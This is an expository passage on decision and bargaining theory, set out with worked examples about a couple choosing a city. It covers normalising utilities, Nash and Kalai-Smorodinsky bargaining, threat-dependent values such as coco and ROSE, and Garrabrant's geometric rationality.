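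Karni and Weymark's condition requires a tie between Atlanta and California for the couple, because the two options are one full unit apart for each spouse. Someone who accepts the original utilities will object that Bob stands to lose nine times as much as Alice. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and defend this as an ethical judgement. Range normalisation therefore suits cases where there is no other way to compare the parts, or where comparing them would be unfair. When better evidence is available, it is a poor choice because it discards that evidence.

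### The case for variance normalisation

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, approach the problem through moral uncertainty. The parts are moral theories, and each theory's weight is the person's credence in it (how likely they think it is to be true). Adding the theories' utilities requires a common scale, and a careless choice of scale can let one theory dominate.

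For example, a person might be 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and give the remaining 0.0001 percent to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views count a saved life as one unit, a lie that saves a billion lives has an expected benefit of about 10⁹ and an expected loss of about 10⁹⁴, so the person must tell the truth because of a view they almost entirely reject.

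To avoid this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose a principle of "equal say", on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They make it precise in two ways. With reasonable further assumptions, the first can lead to variance normalisation, range normalisation or a method based on average distances from the median, and the second can lead to variance normalisation or a method based on the average difference between two options. They tentatively prefer variance normalisation because it is the only method that both versions can lead to, and because it follows from the assumptions they consider most natural.

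Treutlein describes one version of the argument as a vote. Each party submits a utility function, knowing very little about the others, and the whole maximises the sum. If the utility functions have equal variance, every party is equally likely to change which option wins. Treutlein considers the assumptions about ignorance relatively strong, and they are hard to apply to two spouses who know each other's tastes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about the same collaboration, says the search for a principled normalisation "in a certain sense" failed.

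Unlike range, variance depends on how the options are counted, which is a practical drawback. Suppose Alice and Bob list San Francisco and Los Angeles separately, each with the utilities California had before. Recalculating over the four cities gives Atlanta a sum of about 4.87 and each Californian city about 4.77. Atlanta now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed and the couple have no new kind of option.

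Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deal with this by requiring a measure over all the options the agent might ever face. They suggest using the agent's prior probabilities, from before it has learned anything about the world. The scales then stay fixed from one decision to the next. They call this approach broad, in contrast to narrow methods, which recalculate the scales for each decision.

Narrow methods are much easier to use, but they can make the whole's choices cyclic. When there are only two options, range normalisation gives 1 to each part's favourite and 0 to the other option, so adding the utilities of equally weighted parts amounts to counting votes. Three parts can then lead the whole to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, just as three voters can under majority rule. Each decision maximises a sum, but the whole violates transitivity across decisions, so it loses the consistency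 that was the reason for using a weighted sum. Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important to every part, even though a choice about whether to lie may matter enormously to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian.

A broad method avoids these problems but is hard to apply, because the couple would have to know how Atlanta compares with every place they might ever have considered. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing which choice is correct, not giving a rule for making decisions in practice.

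They also report disagreeing among themselves about equal say. Ignoring a person's interests can be unfair to that person, but it is less clear that one can be unfair to a theory. Perhaps a theory should have little influence if little is at stake according to it. Some of them think equal say has no bearing on how theories really compare. It could still be useful for limiting fanaticism, or for proceeding when no true comparison exists.

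According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, if a way of normalising the parts' utilities leads to Pareto-optimal choices and doesn't make one part a dictator, it is sensitive to irrelevant alternatives and sometimes lets parts gain by lying.

### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to a different feature of Harsanyi's argument. Suppose two people have equal claims to a single theatre ticket, and getting it is worth 1 to each of them and missing out is worth 0. With equal weights, giving the ticket to either person has a total utility of 1. Tossing a coin for it has an expected total of ½ + ½ = 1, so a whole that maximises the sum is indifferent between tossing the coin and handing the ticket to one of them. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance. Unequal weights do not help, because the whole would then always give the ticket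 to the person with the larger weight.

Mongin thinks this dispute is about distribution and has little to do with the theorem itself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead class Diamond's objection as a denial of the independence axiom, one of the theorem's premises. The example supports them, because Diamond accepted that the two results were equally good but still preferred a lottery between them to either one, which independence rules out.

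Defenders of independence can point out that the toss always ends with one person holding the ticket and the other without it, just as it would without a toss. If the toss matters, they may say, then losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over, and the utilities should reflect this. This reply preserves the axiom and is plausible for two people who would resent favouritism. It is less plausible for the drives of one person, which may have no preferences about how the person makes decisions. Only the whole person would then prefer fairness, as in Hänni's doubt about Pareto indifference.

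Diamond's preference can be consistent without satisfying independence. Danan studies wholes that use a range of weights and judge each option by the weights least favourable to it. Suppose the two people's weights add up to 1 and each can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Giving one person the ticket for certain is then worth only 0.3, because the least favourable weights put 0.3 on that person. The coin toss is worth 0.5 under all the weights. A wider range of weights produces a stronger preference for the toss and larger violations of independence.

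### Two cake-lovers

Richard Ngo has a similar objection about a divisible good. Two agents each want as much cake as possible, and their utilities are linear, so the tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. They plan to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If one has a greater weight, it gets all the cake. If their weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care how it divides the cake, and the slightest incentive could make it give everything to either of them. So no choice of weights makes it prefer an even split.

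Ngo thinks such problems show that nothing protects each agent's interests separately after the merger. He accepts that one could treat them as the ordinary mismatch between an ideal theory and reality, but he considers the lack of protection more important.

One reply is that agents with linear utilities should accept a winner-takes-all arrangement if their prospects are good enough. An agent whose utility is linear in cake values a half chance of ten cakes exactly as much as five for certain. Suppose the merged agent will have ten bags of flour, and one of the original agents wants chocolate cake and the other lemon. By the time of baking, a bag will make 1.2 cakes of one flavour and 1 of the other, and each flavour is equally likely to be the one that yields more. Splitting the flour evenly gives each agent an expected 5 × 1.1 = 5.5 cakes. Using all of it for the higher-yielding flavour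 gives each agent a half chance of 12 cakes, or an expected 6. Both should therefore prefer the merged agent with equal weights, even though it will leave one of them with nothing.

This reply depends on the agents having similar prospects when they merge. If chocolate cake is certain to need less flour, equal weights give the lemon-lover nothing, and the lemon-lover will refuse to merge. Raising the lemon-lover's weight to 1.2 times the other's makes the merged agent indifferent between all divisions of the flour, and raising it any further gives the lemon-lover all of it. The two could toss a coin beforehand to decide which of them the merged agent will serve. The resulting agent satisfies the VNM axioms, but the loser has good reason to back out.

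Ngo's result also depends on the utilities being linear. People usually care less about a tenth cake than about a first. If each agent's utility is the square root of the number of cakes it gets, a merged agent that weights them equally divides ten cakes evenly, for a total utility of 2√5, or about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 if one agent gets them all. If one agent's weight is doubled, that agent gets eight cakes and the other agent gets two. The merged agent therefore strictly prefers a compromise, and adjusting the weights can produce any division the two agents could negotiate.

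The difference comes from the shape of the frontier, because coin tosses matter only where it is straight. With square-root utilities the frontier curves outwards, so each point on it is the only best point for some choice of weights, and the whole gains nothing from tossing a coin. With linear utilities the frontier is a straight line. If the weights match its slope, every point on it is equally good, and with any other weights one of its ends is best. Diamond's ticket also produces a straight frontier, running from a certain win for one person to a certain win for the other.

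Flat stretches are not rare, however. Whenever an agent chooses from a finite list of options and can use lotteries, its frontier consists of corners joined by straight lines. If the options are many and varied, the lines are short and a weighted sum can come close to any compromise. But Alice and Bob, who must choose one city for the rest of their lives, have a frontier with a single line, so a small change in Alice's weight, from just below nine times Bob's to just above, moves them from California to Atlanta.

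### A part that loses by joining

Parts that can refuse to cooperate raise a further problem for choosing the weights by normalisation. Treutlein gives an example with two players who each choose between two actions:

| | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both act selfishly | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 makes a concession | −1 | 3 |
| Only player 2 makes a concession | −3 | −1 |
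| Both make a concession | −4 | 2 |

If the four results count equally, the two players' utilities have the same variance, so variance normalisation leaves their relative weights unchanged. The sum is highest, at 2, when only player 1 makes a concession. Player 1 then gets −1, but would get 0 without an agreement, so a rational player 1 would not take part.

How serious this is depends on whether the parts can leave, as a state can leave a union but a moral theory cannot leave the deliberations of someone who half believes it. For parts that can leave, Treutlein recommends reversing the order by first choosing a point on the frontier that benefits everyone, then calculating the weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum.

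## Bargaining between the parts

Treutlein's advice to choose a point on the frontier before calculating any weights requires a method for choosing it. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, offers several. The best known comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) asked what two people should expect from a chance to cooperate if they are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally good at bargaining. His method uses what each of them would get if they failed to agree, but doesn't require a common scale for their utilities.

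### The procedure

1. Fix the disagreement point d, which lists the utility each part gets if there is no agreement.
2. List the feasible lotteries, and discard any that would leave some part below its disagreement utility.
3. Give each part a bargaining power w, with the powers adding up to 1. The parts have equal power unless there is a reason to favour one, such as a person's greater credence in one of two moral theories.
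4. Choose the lottery that maximises the weighted product of the parts' gains:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

The result is the Nash bargaining solution. With equal powers, it is enough to multiply the gains together.

Nash illustrates the method with Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Their disagreement point is that each keeps what he has. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so a rule that maximised the sum of their gains would leave it with Bill, giving gains of 14 and 4 and a product of 56. Giving Jack the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh but increases Jack's by a quarter. With equal bargaining powers, a small change is an improvement whenever it raises one part's gain by a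 larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

### Atlanta or Boston by lottery

Suppose California is no longer an option for Alice and Bob, and each of them would get 0 without an agreement. As before, Atlanta gives them utilities of 2 and 1, and Boston gives them 1 and 3. If they choose Atlanta with probability p and Boston otherwise, Alice's expected utility is 1 + p and Bob's is 3 − 2p. The product is

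(1 + p)(3 − 2p) = 3 + p − 2p²

which is highest when p = 1/4. The couple should therefore use a lottery with a one-in-four chance of Atlanta.

The optimal probability of choosing Atlanta depends on Alice's and Bob's bargaining power. If Alice has power w and Bob has 1 − w, the probability is (5w − 2)/2, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. When Alice has twice Bob's power (w = 2/3), the probability rises to 2/3. The choice is certain to be Boston if Alice's power is 0.4 or less, and Atlanta if it is 0.8 or more.

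Two other rules also measure gains from the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, proposed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975), gives each part the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any acceptable agreement. From (0, 0), Alice could gain at most 2 and Bob at most 3, and a 3/7 chance of Atlanta gives each of them 5/7 of their maximum. The egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible, which for this couple means equal gains.

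| Rule | Chance of Atlanta from (0, 0) | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Chance of Atlanta from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Nash | 1/4 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 3/7 | 1.43 | 2.14 | 1/2 |
| Egalitarian | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2/3 |

Changing the units of Bob's utility has no effect on the Nash solution. If we multiply his utilities by ten, every lottery's product becomes ten times larger, and the same lottery still has the largest. Adding a constant to his utilities has no effect either, because his disagreement utility changes by the same amount and his gains stay the same.

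A real change in the disagreement point, by contrast, can change the outcome. Suppose failing to agree would be exactly as bad for each spouse as living in the city they like less. The disagreement point is then (1, 1), and the gains are p for Alice and 2 − 2p for Bob. Their product, 2p(1 − p), is highest at p = 1/2, so Alice's chance of getting her way doubles. Measured from (0, 0), Boston gives Bob three times as much as Atlanta, while Atlanta gives Alice only twice as much as Boston. Measured from (1, 1), each spouse gains only from the city they prefer, so this difference disappears. Range normalisation with two options loses the same information.

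The procedure also requires the couple to be willing to choose between the cities by lottery. If they aren't, the Nash rule selects Boston from (0, 0), because its product is 3 and Atlanta's is 2. From (1, 1), both products are zero, so the rule ranks the cities equally.

### Nash's four axioms

Nash derived the product from general conditions on how the agreement should depend on the problem:

- Efficiency: no feasible agreement is better for both parts.
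- Symmetry: if swapping the parts leaves the set of feasible gains unchanged, they gain equally. Nash interprets this as equal bargaining skill, and dropping it allows unequal bargaining powers.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a part's utility scale does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, it remains the choice. The diner with the frog's legs violated this condition.

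The product rule satisfies all four. To prove that no other rule does, we can take any bargaining problem, find the agreement with the largest product of gains, and choose scales that put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and this agreement at (1, 1). Alice and Bob's disagreement point is already (0, 0), so we only need to multiply her utilities by 0.8 and his by 0.4. Atlanta becomes (1.6, 0.4) and Boston becomes (0.8, 1.2).

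On these scales, no feasible agreement has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parts could choose a lottery that gives it a small probability and otherwise keeps (1, 1). Near (1, 1), the product rises whenever the sum rises, so this lottery would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product available.

All the feasible gains therefore fit inside a larger symmetric set in which the two parts' gains add up to at most 2. From the larger set, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). The feasible gains include (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is also the choice from them alone. By scale invariance, returning to the original scales doesn't change the agreement, which is the one with the largest product of gains.

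### A scale on which utilitarians and egalitarians agree

Unlike Nash's rule, the sum and the egalitarian solution both depend on the units, and changing the units shifts them in opposite directions. If we multiply Bob's original utilities by ten, the sum is highest for Boston, while the egalitarian solution is Atlanta, where Bob still gets more than Alice. If we divide his original utilities by ten instead, the sum is highest for Atlanta and the egalitarian solution is Boston.

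Garrabrant showed that the utilitarian and egalitarian approaches agree on the Nash solution under one choice of units. For Alice and Bob, these are the units from Nash's proof, which multiply her utilities by 0.8 and his by 0.4. The spouses' utilities then sum to 2 in both cities and in every lottery between them, so a utilitarian would accept any of these lotteries. An egalitarian picks the lottery with a 1/4 chance of Atlanta, which gives each spouse 1.

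The general proof covers any number of parts with any positive bargaining powers. Suppose each part's utility is measured from the disagreement point and some lottery gives every part a positive gain. Let A be the lottery that maximises the average of the logarithms of the parts' gains, weighted by their bargaining powers. A is the Nash solution because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Rescale each part's utility so that its gain from A is 1.

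Suppose some lottery B had a weighted average gain of 1 + ε, with ε > 0. Replacing A by B with a small probability q would raise the weighted average gain by qε. For small x, log(1 + x) is approximately x, so the weighted average of the logarithms would also rise by approximately qε. That is impossible, because A already maximises that average. Therefore no lottery has a weighted average gain above 1, so A is a utilitarian choice.

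A is also an egalitarian choice. If a lottery raised the smallest gain above 1, every part's gain would exceed 1, and so would the weighted average.

Conversely, suppose a utilitarian choice gives every part a gain of exactly 1 on some scale. No lottery then has a weighted arithmetic average gain above 1. A weighted geometric average is never larger than the arithmetic average with the same weights, so no lottery's geometric average exceeds 1 either, and the choice must be the Nash solution. The scale is therefore unique, apart from multiplying every part's units by the same number.

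If someone is drawn to both utilitarianism and egalitarianism but has no independent way to compare the parts' utilities, the theorem gives them a good reason to use the Nash solution. It does not show that a unit of Alice's utility is really worth twice as much as a unit of Bob's. That ratio comes from the slope of the frontier between Atlanta and Boston, and it changes with the options. If the couple can definitely go to California, which is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, the Nash solution from (0, 0) is a 17/18 chance of California and a 1/18 chance of Atlanta. The scale on which utilitarianism and egalitarianism agree then counts a unit of Alice's utility nine times as much as a unit of Bob's.

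Because the weights vary in this way, parts that bargain over each decision separately can miss improvements, as in the example of the person whose ambitious and sociable parts had different weights on weekdays and at weekends. The parts can avoid this by bargaining once over a plan that covers all their decisions, but the resulting preferences over lotteries may violate the VNM independence axiom.

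### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Suppose Alice and Bob can also move to Chicago, which is worth 0 to her and 5 to him. From (0, 0), the Nash solution gives them the same expected utilities as before, so they can keep their 1/4 chance of Atlanta. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves in Bob's favour because the most he could get has risen from 3 to 5. It now gives them the same expected utilities as a 1/9 chance of Atlanta and an 8/9 chance of Boston. Without Chicago, the chance of Atlanta was 3/7.

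If Chicago was available and then drops out, Bob has lost his best prospect, and one might expect him to settle for less, even though it may seem absurd for him to benefit from a city that would give Alice nothing. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, reports that critics reject the axiom partly because losing options can change the balance of bargaining power, and a rule that satisfies the axiom cannot fully reflect the change.

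Nash's original defence was that two rational people who consider an agreement fair should be willing to rule out some of the agreements they are not going to make. Ruling out Chicago gives Alice and Bob no reason to reopen their bargain. *Independence and implementation* (2011) reports that he also replied that people often don't know which alternatives are available, so a proposed compromise competes only with others that are fairly similar to it. This reply is good when the options are open-ended, as they are for someone planning a career, but weaker for a couple with a short list of cities.

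Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with a monotonicity condition. Roughly, if one part can now get more at every level of the other part's utility, it should not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose a person's ambitious part gets 1 from a weekend of work and 0 from a weekend with friends, while their sociable part gets the reverse. A mixed weekend gives each part 0.75, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash solution is the mixed weekend. Then a new plan becomes available, giving the ambitious part 1 and the sociable part 0.7. For every level of the ambitious part's utility, the sociable part can do at least as well as before, and usually better. Yet the Nash solution switches to the new plan, because the product of the two utilities is 0.7, compared with about 0.56 for the mixed weekend. The sociable part therefore drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky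 solution gives each part about 0.77, through a 10/13 chance of the new plan and a 3/13 chance of a weekend with friends.

#### A family of solutions between the two

Nakamura weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives so that it applies only when all the parts have the same maximum gain, both before and after the options disappear. This allows a family of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as special cases. The simplest rules in the family divide each part's gain by the largest gain it could get, then score each agreement by a weighted product of the results, using the weights in a fixed range that are least favourable to that agreement. They choose the agreement with the highest score. Danan similarly uses a range of weights, but in a sum.

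The rule is Nash's when the range contains only equal weights. If the range contains every possible set of weights, the least favourable set puts all the weight on the part that gets the smallest fraction of its maximum, which gives Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. For Alice and Bob, choosing between Atlanta and Boston with a disagreement point of (0, 0), letting Alice's weight vary from 0.45 to 0.55 leads to a 3/8 chance of Atlanta. A range from 3/7 to 4/7 gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky chance of 3/7, and widening it further makes no difference.

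The weakened axiom and standard conditions together allow a much larger family of rules. Nakamura describes each as the rule of an optimistic arbitrator who consults several inequality-averse experts and accepts the most favourable assessment of each agreement. Two more conditions, which Nakamura motivates with a problem about choosing production technologies over several periods, narrow the family to the simpler rules. Even these conditions don't determine how wide the range of weights should be. The family makes the disagreement between Nash and his critics more precise but doesn't settle it.

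De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, describes bargaining in terms of the goods and lotteries at stake, not just utilities. Recovering Nash's result in that setting requires an additional condition, that preferences about unavailable options don't affect the outcome. Relative utilitarianism violates this kind of condition when Bob's opinion of California is taken as evidence of how much he cares about Boston.

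### Threats

If an agreement depends on the disagreement point, each party has a reason to make disagreement worse for the other. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to include such threats. Each player first chooses what to do if negotiations fail, and the two then bargain from the resulting disagreement point.

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) show that the leading solutions all give the same answer when players can make binding agreements, pay each other, and have utilities that are linear in money. They call this answer the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". Each player first receives half of the largest total the two could earn together. The loser of a hypothetical contest, in which each player tries to maximise their own earnings minus the other's, then pays the winner half of the winning margin.

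Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog vendors, who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1. If both choose the beach, they split its customers equally and earn $300 and $100. They earn the most together, $680, when the $3 vendor goes to the beach and the $1 vendor goes to the airport. In the imagined contest, both go to the beach and the $3 vendor wins by $200. The coco values are therefore 680/2 + 200/2 = $440 and 680/2 − 200/2 = $240. To reach these values, the $3 vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays the other $160. If they could not make payments, under the Nash solution they would take turns at the beach, for average earnings of $420 and $140.

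*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to bargaining solutions. It proves that Nash's solution is the only scale-invariant one that satisfies an axiom based on this decomposition. People who reject independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore have another way to derive Nash's solution.

The vendors' contest is harmless, because both would go to the beach anyway without an agreement. But the coco value can reward people for acquiring ways to hurt each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022) points out that if one player gains an option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first can demand $500 for not using it.

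For example, suppose Dan can mend Carol's fence, which would cost him $2 and be worth $10 to her. The best total is $8, and Dan can tie the contest by doing nothing, so the coco value gives each of them $4. Carol pays Dan $6 for the repair. Now suppose Dan buys a siren that would do Carol $1,000 of harm and cost nothing to sound. The best total is still $8, but Dan can win the contest by $1,000, so his coco value rises to $504 and hers falls to −$496. Dan never sounds the siren, but Carol is far worse off than if he had neither mended the fence nor threatened her. Treutlein likewise shows that Nash bargaining from a threat point can produce a worse outcome than an equilibrium without agreement.

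#### Rejecting the axiom behind threats

Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. The players' values must add up to the largest possible total. A player who earns more than the other in every outcome must have the higher value. Adding a constant to a player's earnings must add the same constant to that player's value. Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones must leave the players' values the same. A player who gains a strategy must not end up with a lower value, a condition they call monotonicity in strategies.

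Diffractor rejects monotonicity in strategies, the requirement that giving a player more options cannot reduce the value he gets. Carol might reasonably pay Dan a lot to prevent harm that he would otherwise cause through no choice of his own. Monotonicity implies that she must pay just as much when he could leave the siren alone. Diffractor gives the counterexample of Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that its driver sometimes swerve, so the extra option would make that driver worse off.

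Diffractor's later alternative, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, drops this axiom. With two players, one is assumed to move first and to expect the other to maximize their own payoff. The first player can pay the second just enough to do something more productive instead, and keeps the largest surplus this can produce. The second player gets the rest of the highest combined payoff. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what they get under the two possible orders.

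In the fence example, Carol's only possible action is to pay, and the most Dan can earn by acting alone is $0. The ROSE value gives him $0 and her $8, so she pays $2 to cover the repair. The siren makes no difference, because sounding it would not increase Dan's own earnings.

This result protects Carol, but gives Dan no share of the benefit from his work. A baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away has a similar problem, because the ROSE value gives the customer the loaf for almost nothing. Agreeing on a price before baking lets the baker recover the cost of the ingredients, but still leaves almost no profit. The ROSE value also leaves players some reason to threaten each other. A player can still gain from an action that does the other player no harm unless they refuse to cooperate. The reward for such a threat depends on how much the threatener gains when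 the other player gives in, so making the harm worse doesn't keep increasing the reward, whereas under the coco value it does.

### Parts that cannot leave

Parts that can leave an agreement can also leave in groups. Treutlein shows that a Nash bargain among three or more players may be unstable because some of them would do better by cooperating among themselves. If players who fail to agree return to the equilibrium without cooperation, there may be no stable agreement that is better for everyone, because two players who cooperate can make a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

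The meaning of "no agreement" is less clear for drives and moral theories, which cannot leave. Treutlein encounters a similar problem with agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate. They might each act on a compromise, but they never negotiate, so "no agreement" cannot mean that negotiations failed.

One way to set the disagreement point is to predict what the parts would do if they reached no compromise. Diffractor suggests using an equilibrium, in which each player's fallback is the best response to the other's, so that nobody's fallback is a threat made only to win concessions. But there are usually many equilibria, and choosing among them is another bargaining problem. A reader replied that an agent who chooses a policy in advance may have good reason to commit to a threat, so threats could be part of a realistic disagreement point. If the parts always reach an agreement,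 it is also impossible to observe what would have happened without one, so the approach is most useful for drives that sometimes reach a deadlock. For example, if someone who cannot choose between their current job and a new one usually stays, the current job is a natural disagreement point.

The parts may also have to bargain before they know what each would get if they disagreed. Suppose Alice and Bob think the disagreement point is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 1). If they bargain now from the average, (0.5, 0.5), the Nash solution gives a 3/8 chance of Atlanta. If they wait until they know the disagreement point, the chance will be 1/4 or 1/2, which also averages 3/8. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 5/11 now and an average of 13/28 if they wait. Since 13/28 is slightly higher, Alice would prefer to wait and Bob would prefer to settle now. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement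 points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun 2021) characterises a family of solutions for such cases that includes the Nash and egalitarian solutions.

A simpler approach sets the disagreement point at each part's worst available result. For Atlanta and Boston this is (1, 1), and the Nash solution gives each city an equal chance. But suppose the couple could also move to Dallas, which is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The disagreement point becomes (0, 1), and the Nash solution is Boston for certain. Alice loses her 50% chance of Atlanta because the options now include a city she would hate, even though neither of them wants to go there. This is a strong reason not to use worst results as the disagreement point.

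A better baseline for such parts is an equal chance of being in charge. If a coin toss decided which spouse chose the city, Alice would expect 1.5 and Bob would expect 2. Nothing improves on this for both of them, so they should keep the coin toss. Adding Dallas does not change the baseline, because it is neither spouse's favourite. Often the parts can do better than a toss. With the original three weekend plans, a toss gives the ambitious and sociable parts 0.5 each, and both prefer the mixed weekend. When the parts are moral theories, each theory's chance of being in charge can instead be the person's credence in it.

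Two of the newer solutions build in something similar. In a choice between Atlanta and Boston, the ROSE approach gives each city a 1/2 chance whether the disagreement point is (0, 0) or (1, 1). The disagreement point matters only when it limits how much a part can demand. In some other problems, ROSE permits several answers. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) characterises a solution that first gives each of n players one nth of their best possible payoff, then divides the rest equally. This solution also gives Atlanta a 1/2 chance from both disagreement points, but its equal division requires a common scale, which the Nash solution does not.

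An equal chance of control is a judgement about what the parts are entitled to, not a prediction of what would happen if they disagreed. This affects which of Nash's axioms need defending. Nakamura notes that if the goal is to maximise some independent measure of welfare, the usual criticism of independence of irrelevant alternatives no longer applies, because bargaining power doesn't matter. Scale invariance becomes the doubtful axiom instead. If we keep independence of irrelevant alternatives and require only that the rule ignore changes of unit applied equally to every part, the plain sum and the egalitarian solution become acceptable alongside Nash's. For parts that cannot leave, the main reason to use the Nash solution is therefore the lack of a trustworthy common scale.

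## Geometric rationality as a preference over lotteries

A plan that covers all of an agent's decisions is a lottery, because its outcome depends on uncertain events. Choosing between such plans requires a ranking of lotteries, whereas a bargaining solution only picks the best result from a given set. In 2022 Garrabrant proposed a ranking based on Nash's product.

*Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational* gives each part a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a utility function whose values lie in a fixed interval, such as 0 to 1. A lottery's score is the weighted geometric average of the parts' expected utilities:

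G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ

The whole is geometrically rational if it finds L at least as good as M exactly when G(L) ≥ G(M). With two equally weighted parts, G(L) is the square root of the product of their expected utilities under L. An agent with only one part ranks lotteries by expected utility, so a VNM agent is a special case. Garrabrant says this definition is not good enough for general use and restricts it to the one post. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) also uses the name more loosely for a group of techniques that includes Nash bargaining and some methods of betting and learning.

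### Why the order of the averages matters

The definition first takes the ordinary average of each part's utility over outcomes, and then the geometric average across the parts. Suppose a lottery sends Alice and Bob to Atlanta with probability 1/4 and to Boston otherwise. Their expected utilities are 1.25 and 2.5, so the lottery's score is about 1.77, higher than Atlanta's 1.41 or Boston's 1.73. If we also used geometric averages over outcomes, the lottery would score about 1.65, between the two cities' scores.

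The logarithm shows why. If an agent takes a geometric average of some quantity v over outcomes, the logarithm of its score is

p₁ log v(x₁) + p₂ log v(x₂) + … + pₙ log v(xₙ)

This is an expected utility, with log v as the utility function. A higher logarithm always means a higher score, so if v is positive, the agent satisfies all four VNM axioms, including independence. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) proves the same for a large family of averages, which apply an increasing function to the values, take the ordinary average and then invert the function. The mathematics of such averages is older than the VNM theorem. Muliere traces it to Kolmogorov and de Finetti and relates their results to expected utility.

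According to StrivingForLegibility, one way to go beyond the VNM axioms is to mix two kinds of average. Using the same kind twice doesn't help, because a geometric average of geometric averages is a single geometric average over all pairs of a part and an outcome, and an ordinary average of ordinary averages is Harsanyi's weighted sum. Garrabrant's definition mixes the two by taking a geometric average of expected utilities, which are themselves ordinary averages. The logarithm of the score is then a weighted sum of the logarithms of expected utilities, and this doesn't reduce to a single average because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

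The two uses of the geometric average also express different concerns. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* imagines offering a total utilitarian a 51 percent chance of creating a second populated Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying this one. Maximising expected utility means accepting. A geometric average over outcomes means refusing, because any chance of an outcome with utility zero brings the score down to zero. The agent would refuse even if the chance of destruction were one in a trillion, which violates continuity. (Strictly, it violates independence too, since mixing the zero outcome into two unequal lotteries makes them tie.)

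Garrabrant's ranking penalizes leaving one part with very little while another has a lot, rather than risk itself. If every part thinks two Earths are twice as good as one, the gamble raises every part's expected utility, so the agent accepts it. The ranking is complete and transitive because it gives every lottery a number, and continuous because that number changes smoothly with the probabilities, so independence is the only VNM axiom it violates.

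### What the couple prefers

The ranking reproduces the choices in Garrabrant's story about Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob have equal weights, so comparing products gives the same ranking as comparing scores.

| Option | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Atlanta with probability 1/4, otherwise Boston | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.125 |
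| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 |
| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

If the couple must choose between Boston and Atlanta, they choose Boston, where the product of their utilities is 3 rather than 2. When there is an 80 percent chance of California, Atlanta becomes the better backup, with a product of 9.84 against 8.6 for Boston. The two plans differ only if Bob gets no offer, so independence requires the couple to rank them as they rank the two cities. The ranking reverses because the product depends on percentage changes in utility. Choosing Atlanta over Boston as the backup raises Alice's expected utility by 20 percent but lowers Bob's by less than 5 percent, because most of his expected utility now comes from California.

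The reversal also happens at chances well below 80 percent. If the offer has probability q, the product for "otherwise Atlanta" exceeds the product for "otherwise Boston" by (9q − 1)(1 − q), so Atlanta is the better backup when q is between 1/9 and 1. If the couple can also use a lottery as their backup, the change is gradual. The best lottery gives Atlanta a 25 percent chance when the California offer has no chance, about 47 percent when the offer has a 10 percent chance, and 100 percent once the offer's chance reaches 3/11 (about 27 percent).

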